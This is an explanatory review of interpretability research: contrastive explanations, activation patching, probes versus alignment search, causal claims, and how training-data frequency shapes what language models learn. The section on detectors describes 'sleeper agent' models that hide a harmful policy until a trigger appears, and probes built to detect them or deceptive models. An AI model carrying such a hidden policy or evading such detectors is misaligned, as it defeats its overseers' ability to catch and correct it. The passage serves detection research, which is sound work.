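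The derivation is exact only for a linear final layer. In most language models, the last steps also include a normalisation, which divides the representation by a measure of its own size. The projection still works if it is applied after that division, but if it is applied before, removing one part of the representation changes the divisor for everything else. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error that comes from treating the divisor as fixed in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small. Estimates of the direct effects of the model's attention heads, which move information between words, were off by 49 percent on average. The error fell to zero in a version they had fine-tuned to work without the normalisation.

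The method also handles only one foil at a time, so fully explaining one prediction among 27 professions takes 26 comparisons. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that future work could contrast the fact with several foils at once. Averaging over the foils would be risky. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) show why in *Beyond Mean Foils*, using CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. They selected image regions whose masking lowered the main object's score by more than it lowered the average score for other objects. For 41 to 65 percent of these regions, masking lowered at least one other object's score by more than it lowered the main object's.

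### From class labels to the next word

Choosing foils is harder for a language model, which selects each word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, extended the approach to this setting. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Standard methods for finding the most influential input word tend to select "from", which explains little more than why the next word ends in "-ing". The important word is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

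Yin and Neubig did this by adapting three existing methods. The simplest erases each input word *i* in turn and computes

*S(i) = [q(target) − q<sub>−i</sub>(target)] − [q(foil) − q<sub>−i</sub>(foil)]*

where *q* is the model's output for a word and *q<sub>−i</sub>* is its output with word *i* erased. This requires a separate run of the model for every input word. The other two methods use gradients, which estimate the effects of small changes to all the input words together. They are faster, but they only approximate an intervention.

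Yin and Neubig tested the explanations on sentences where grammar dictates which earlier word should matter, such as "teenagers" for "themselves". Contrastive explanations mostly ranked that word higher than ordinary explanations did. But this test assumes that the model relies on the same word a grammarian would, the kind of assumption Elazar warns against. Their user study avoids the problem by asking people to predict GPT-2's choice between two words. Ten graduate students were right 61.4 percent of the time without an explanation. Making the explanation contrastive raised their accuracy from 64.0 to 65.6 percent with one method and from 63.1 to 64.6 percent with another. The gains were statistically significant but small.

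They also handled large numbers of foils by grouping them according to the input words that mattered. When the target was "he", for example, "she", "her" and "hers" formed a group. Researchers can then explain why the model chose the target over a whole group of similar words.

*The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) disputes the formula and argues that a difference of probabilities stops being contrastive when the target is much more likely than the foil. Suppose erasing a word lowers the target's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises the foil's from 0.001 to 0.002. The difference score is 0.301, almost all of it from the target, although the foil is still very unlikely. Jacovi's measure gives only 0.002.

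Conti and colleagues compared the two scores on speech translation, where a word like English "curious" has to become masculine or feminine in French. They used each score to map which parts of the audio were important. The difference score's maps correlated at 0.93 with ordinary, non-contrastive maps, while those from Jacovi's measure correlated at 0.33. They then deleted the top 5 percent of audio features as ranked by Jacovi's measure. Among the feminine words for which the model still produced one of the two forms, more than 70 percent became masculine. Only about 30 percent of masculine words ever switched the other way, perhaps because masculine is the model's default.

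Their objection is weaker if *q* is the model's raw score for a word, because the foil's score then counts equally however unlikely the foil is. Even so, Eberle and colleagues used raw scores and found that contrastive and ordinary explanations became more alike as the model's certainty increased.

In the follow-up *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) make Elazar's criticism of their own field, that studies had found gender encoded in speech models without showing that it affected the output. In the more accurate of the two model types they studied, first-person pronouns such as "I" helped link a gendered word to the speaker's voice. They looked only at the 37 to 47 percent of examples where deleting audio had changed the gender, so the others may work differently.

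Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used differences in raw scores to study the mistakes of small Qwen3 models on standard benchmarks. The fact was the first wrong token (a word or part of a word), and the foil was a token that would have led the model back toward a correct answer. In one case, the model wrote a comma although the prompt forbade them. The explanation showed that the word "commas" in the prompt did not discourage this in the small model but did in a larger one.

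Tan and colleagues could find a suitable pair of tokens for only 17 to 41 percent of the failures, depending on the benchmark. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained even with a suitable pair. When a mistake builds up over several steps of reasoning, there may be no single wrong token to contrast with a right one.

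## Causal evidence in mechanistic interpretability and in Elazar's later work

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the internal components and computations that produce a model's behaviour. Amnesic probing deletes information, but these researchers more often swap it. Swapping tests something slightly different from deletion, and it also lets researchers check whether the directions that probes find affect the output.

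### Swapping instead of deleting

The basic technique is activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, use pairs of sentence openings such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Patching works like this:

1. Run the model on the plural opening and save its representation of one word at one layer.
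2. Run it on the singular opening, and replace the representation at the same place with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers finish, and check whether the model now prefers "are".

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compare such methods in a benchmark called *MIB*. They mention that replacing a component has an advantage over deleting it, because the component only takes values that the model produces for some input.

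Deletion tests whether the model needs a piece of information, and patching tests whether changing it is enough to change the output. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a film-review model stores the reviewer's opinion twice, as *a* and *b*, each +1 or −1, and answers "positive" when *a* + 2*b* is above zero. For a positive review, setting *b* to zero doesn't change the answer, because *a* keeps the sum above zero. But copying *b* from a negative review makes the sum 1 − 2 = −1, which flips the answer. Deleting or patching *a* alone doesn't change the answer, although the model depends on *a* once *b* is deleted.

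Copying a whole representation moves everything in it, so the result can't show which property mattered. Arora and colleagues therefore swap only the part that lies along one direction *a*, a vector of length one:

*x′ = x + (s·a − x·a) a*

Here *x* is the representation from the singular run and *s* is the one from the plural run. INLP would set the part of *x* along *a* to zero. The swap replaces that part with the corresponding part of *s* and leaves the rest of *x* unchanged.

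The direction can come from the weights of a linear probe. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one in a different way. It starts with a random direction, keeps the model's weights fixed, and adjusts *a* to minimise

*−Σ log p(y<sub>s</sub> | x′)*

where *y<sub>s</sub>* is the word that the other sentence calls for, and the sum runs over the training pairs. DAS thus looks for the direction whose swap does the most to make the model predict "are". Unlike a probe, which learns only from the labels, DAS trains on the model's behaviour.

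### Probe directions against alignment search

Arora and colleagues compared the two on 29 grammatical tasks, using Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. Each method had 400 training examples per task. They measured how far a swap moved the log odds from the original next word towards the other one, so zero means no effect. These are the averages for the model with a billion parameters:

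| Source of the direction | Effect of the swap | Effect after subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The 3.66 is in natural logarithms, so the swap typically multiplied the odds in favour of the other word by about 39. The effect of DAS was far larger, but DAS is flexible enough to produce effects unrelated to grammar. It even produced them in an untrained model. As a control, Arora and colleagues replaced the two expected words with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she", and subtracted the effect on those. After this subtraction, the probe had a larger effect than DAS, as it did for every model with 160 million parameters or more.

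This is more favorable to probes than Elazar's criticism might suggest, since intervening on a direction that a probe finds can be an effective way of changing the output. But in every *CausalGym* task, the correct next word depends on the property being swapped. The paper therefore doesn't test whether probes can distinguish a property the model uses from one it doesn't, which is what Elazar says they can't do.

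Patching also shows where in the network a property matters. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "no" allows the sentence to continue with "any". Arora and colleagues found that the billion-parameter model passes the negation along from word to word. Swapping it has a strong effect at "that" in the early layers, at "has" in the middle layers, and at "landed" in the later layers. Probes and DAS largely agreed on these locations. A test at the last layer alone would miss most of them, and the result on phrase boundaries in BERT had the same problem.

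*MIB* sets a harder test, because it checks whether a model follows a particular procedure. In one task, the hypothesis is that the model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and for 30 + 47 it is 0. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

None of the methods did this well. Results were at chance for Google's Gemma-2 2B and showed faint signs of success for Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. The methods did much better on multiple-choice questions, where the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. In Gemma-2, DAS directions for the position gave the predicted output in 79 percent of swaps, averaged over layers, compared with 56 percent for selected individual numbers in the representation and 48 percent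 for features from a sparse autoencoder. All three methods used the benchmark's own score in training, so this gave DAS no advantage over the other two.

Mueller and colleagues did not include linear probes, so *MIB* can't confirm or overturn the earlier comparison. It does show that features learned without reference to the output, such as those of a sparse autoencoder, can be a worse guide than the raw numbers to what the model uses.

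### How far the field accepts the distinction

Researchers who accept Elazar's distinction have begun to scrutinise interventions too. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence using a three-step ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first step is association, the second is the average effect of an intervention, and the third is what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. They place probing on the first step and cite amnesic probing as evidence of the gap between the first and second steps. They place patching on the second step, and object when researchers call a component that passes a patching test "the" mechanism, because another component might have done equally well.

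They collected 185 claims from 50 papers and compared the wording of each with its method to see how often claims go beyond the evidence. The wording of 53.5 percent of the claims could suggest more than the method supports. Language models assigned the labels and agreed only moderately on the size of the gap.

A bigger problem is that the scheme puts "encodes" on the highest step. Elazar uses that word for what a probe can recover, so a careful sentence in his terms would count as a two-step exaggeration. Claims with a two-step gap, typically probing results reported with "encodes", made up 12.4 percent of the total. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers use the word loosely, and present their figure as a measure of possible misreading.

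They may also be too strict about the third step. In medicine, nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but a researcher can run the same prompt through a language model twice and change only one direction in one representation. The comparison doesn't show whether that direction represents honesty, for example, or something that usually accompanies it. Amnesic probing had the same problem when INLP removed correlated features.

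Elazar's clearest statement on mechanistic interpretability is *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey he wrote with 26 co-authors. The survey does not count probing on its own as mechanistic interpretability, and recommends probing mainly as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention. It credits amnesic probing with helping to turn probes into causal tests.

The survey also rejects two inferences from Elazar's earlier work. The first, from a slide in his 2022 talk, is that if removing a property leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, the model does not use it. The survey objects that the model may hold the information elsewhere or reach the answer another way, as in the example with *a* and *b*. The second, from the amnesic probing paper, is that a model cannot use what a probe fails to find. The survey casts doubt on this by warning against taking a low probe score as proof that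 a property is absent.

### When a correlation is enough

Some people train probes only to detect when a model is about to do something harmful. Such a probe has to be reliable, but it doesn't have to explain how the model works. This is the best reply to Elazar's criticism, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* accepts it.

Its main example is a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then follow a hidden harmful policy. The researchers took a few pairs of prompts in which the model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The researchers subtracted the average representation of the "no" prompts from that of the "yes" prompts, and scored new prompts by how far their representations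 lay along the resulting direction. A random triggered prompt had a more than 99 percent chance of scoring higher than a random ordinary one (a measure called AUROC).

This shows that a detector can work without any evidence about whether the model uses the information being detected. But it was probably an easy case, because the two kinds of prompts produced representations so far apart that many other directions would have separated them too. The representations might not be so easy to separate in a model that came to deceive people without anyone training it to.

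Detectors also have to work on data unlike the examples used to build them. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes built on sparse autoencoder features failed when the data changed. They argue that someone who doesn't know why a probe works can't predict when it will stop working.

Evidence that a model uses a feature would help even someone who only wants to detect deception. A model that needs the feature to deceive can't deceive without it, but if the feature is only a by-product, new data or further training could remove it and leave the deception in place. Use is therefore one of the better reasons to expect a detector to keep working, though a detector doesn't require it.

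### Training data as a cause

Interventions on representations don't explain why a model encodes something. Elazar raised this question in his 2022 talk and looked for an answer in the training data. In his example of factual knowledge, a model completing "Barack Obama was born in" might have learned the fact, or it might just pick a place that often appears near Obama's name.

Elazar reported that when the sentence expressed the right relation, 40 percent of BERT's predictions were the answer that appears most often with the subject. When the sentence expressed a different relation, 35 percent still were. That suggests the relation has little effect on BERT's prediction, but as Elazar said, this is only a correlation. Amnesic probing couldn't test whether the link was causal, because there is no clear concept to remove, and retraining BERT on altered data for every hypothesis would have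 cost too much.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate the effect without retraining. They drew a diagram of everything they thought could influence both the data statistic *X* and the prediction *Y*, and used a standard formula to adjust for those influences, *Z*:

*P(Y | do(X)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)*

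The formula compares cases that share the same *z*, then averages over all values of *z*. By this estimate, being the answer that appeared most often with the subject in the training text raised the chance that BERT would predict it by 18.5 percentage points. Being the answer that appeared most often with the sentence's wording raised it by 12.4 points, and having appeared in that exact sentence raised it by only 3.

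These figures depend on the diagram including every common cause, which nobody can check. The adjustment is also coarse, since it puts "Paris" with "France" (31,535 co-occurrences) in the same group as "Paris" with "Germany" (3,042). Because France is also the correct answer to "Paris is the capital of", a model that had learned the fact would give the same answer as one that relied on co-occurrence. Elazar and colleagues reduced this problem by including sentences where the word that usually co-occurs is wrong, such as "Paris is not the capital of", but the true effect could still be smaller than their estimate.

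*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on which Elazar was a senior author, connected the same statistic to representations. For some relations, such as a country and its largest city, a single linear map takes a model's representation of the subject to the representation from which it predicts the answer. Merullo, Smith and colleagues asked why some relations have such a map and others don't. They tested each map by intervention. For example, they used the map for instruments to edit the representation of "Miles Davis" and checked whether the model then predicted that he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

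The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and the answer had appeared together in training. In OLMo-7B, an open model from AI2, the edits almost always worked for relations whose pairs had appeared together about a thousand times on average. The threshold was around two thousand for GPT-J and four thousand for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, the threshold hardly depended on how far training had progressed.

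A model can know rare facts without having a linear map for them. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time, but the edits worked only 44 percent of the time, and the star and constellation had appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average. If the same holds for other kinds of information, a method that looks only for linear structure will tend to miss what the model learned from few examples. But Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data, so frequent relations could have linear maps for some other reason, such as being simpler.

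In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed the training data of OLMo 2, whose original data and intermediate versions are public. They picked facts that the model had first learned during a short stretch early in training, went back to the start of that stretch, and replaced every document that mentioned both terms of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". They then repeated that part of the training five times for each condition.

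Accuracy on those facts fell, but it remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. When every document that mentioned *either* term was replaced, the model did not learn the facts at all. Moving documents with both terms earlier in training made the model learn the facts sooner. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in any of these experiments, so the edits did not simply damage the model.

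The remaining accuracy doesn't mean that co-occurrence explains only part of what a model knows, because Nadkarni and colleagues edited only one stretch of the data. The model had already read earlier documents in which the terms appeared together, and it could also have connected them through a third term. The data can contain redundant copies of the information, just as a representation can. The harsher edit avoids this problem but is less precise, since it replaced between 17 and 44 percent of the documents, compared with at most 5 percent for the milder one.

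They found a similar effect for gender bias. The models were better at identifying whom a pronoun referred to when the pronoun matched the stereotype for a profession. Swapping the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions reduced this difference in both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models.

Editing the whole training set would give stronger evidence than editing one stretch of it, but researchers rarely do this at a realistic scale because of the cost. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one exception from 2026, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of a dataset. By filtering out documents, they could keep a model from acquiring knowledge used as a stand-in for dangerous biology.
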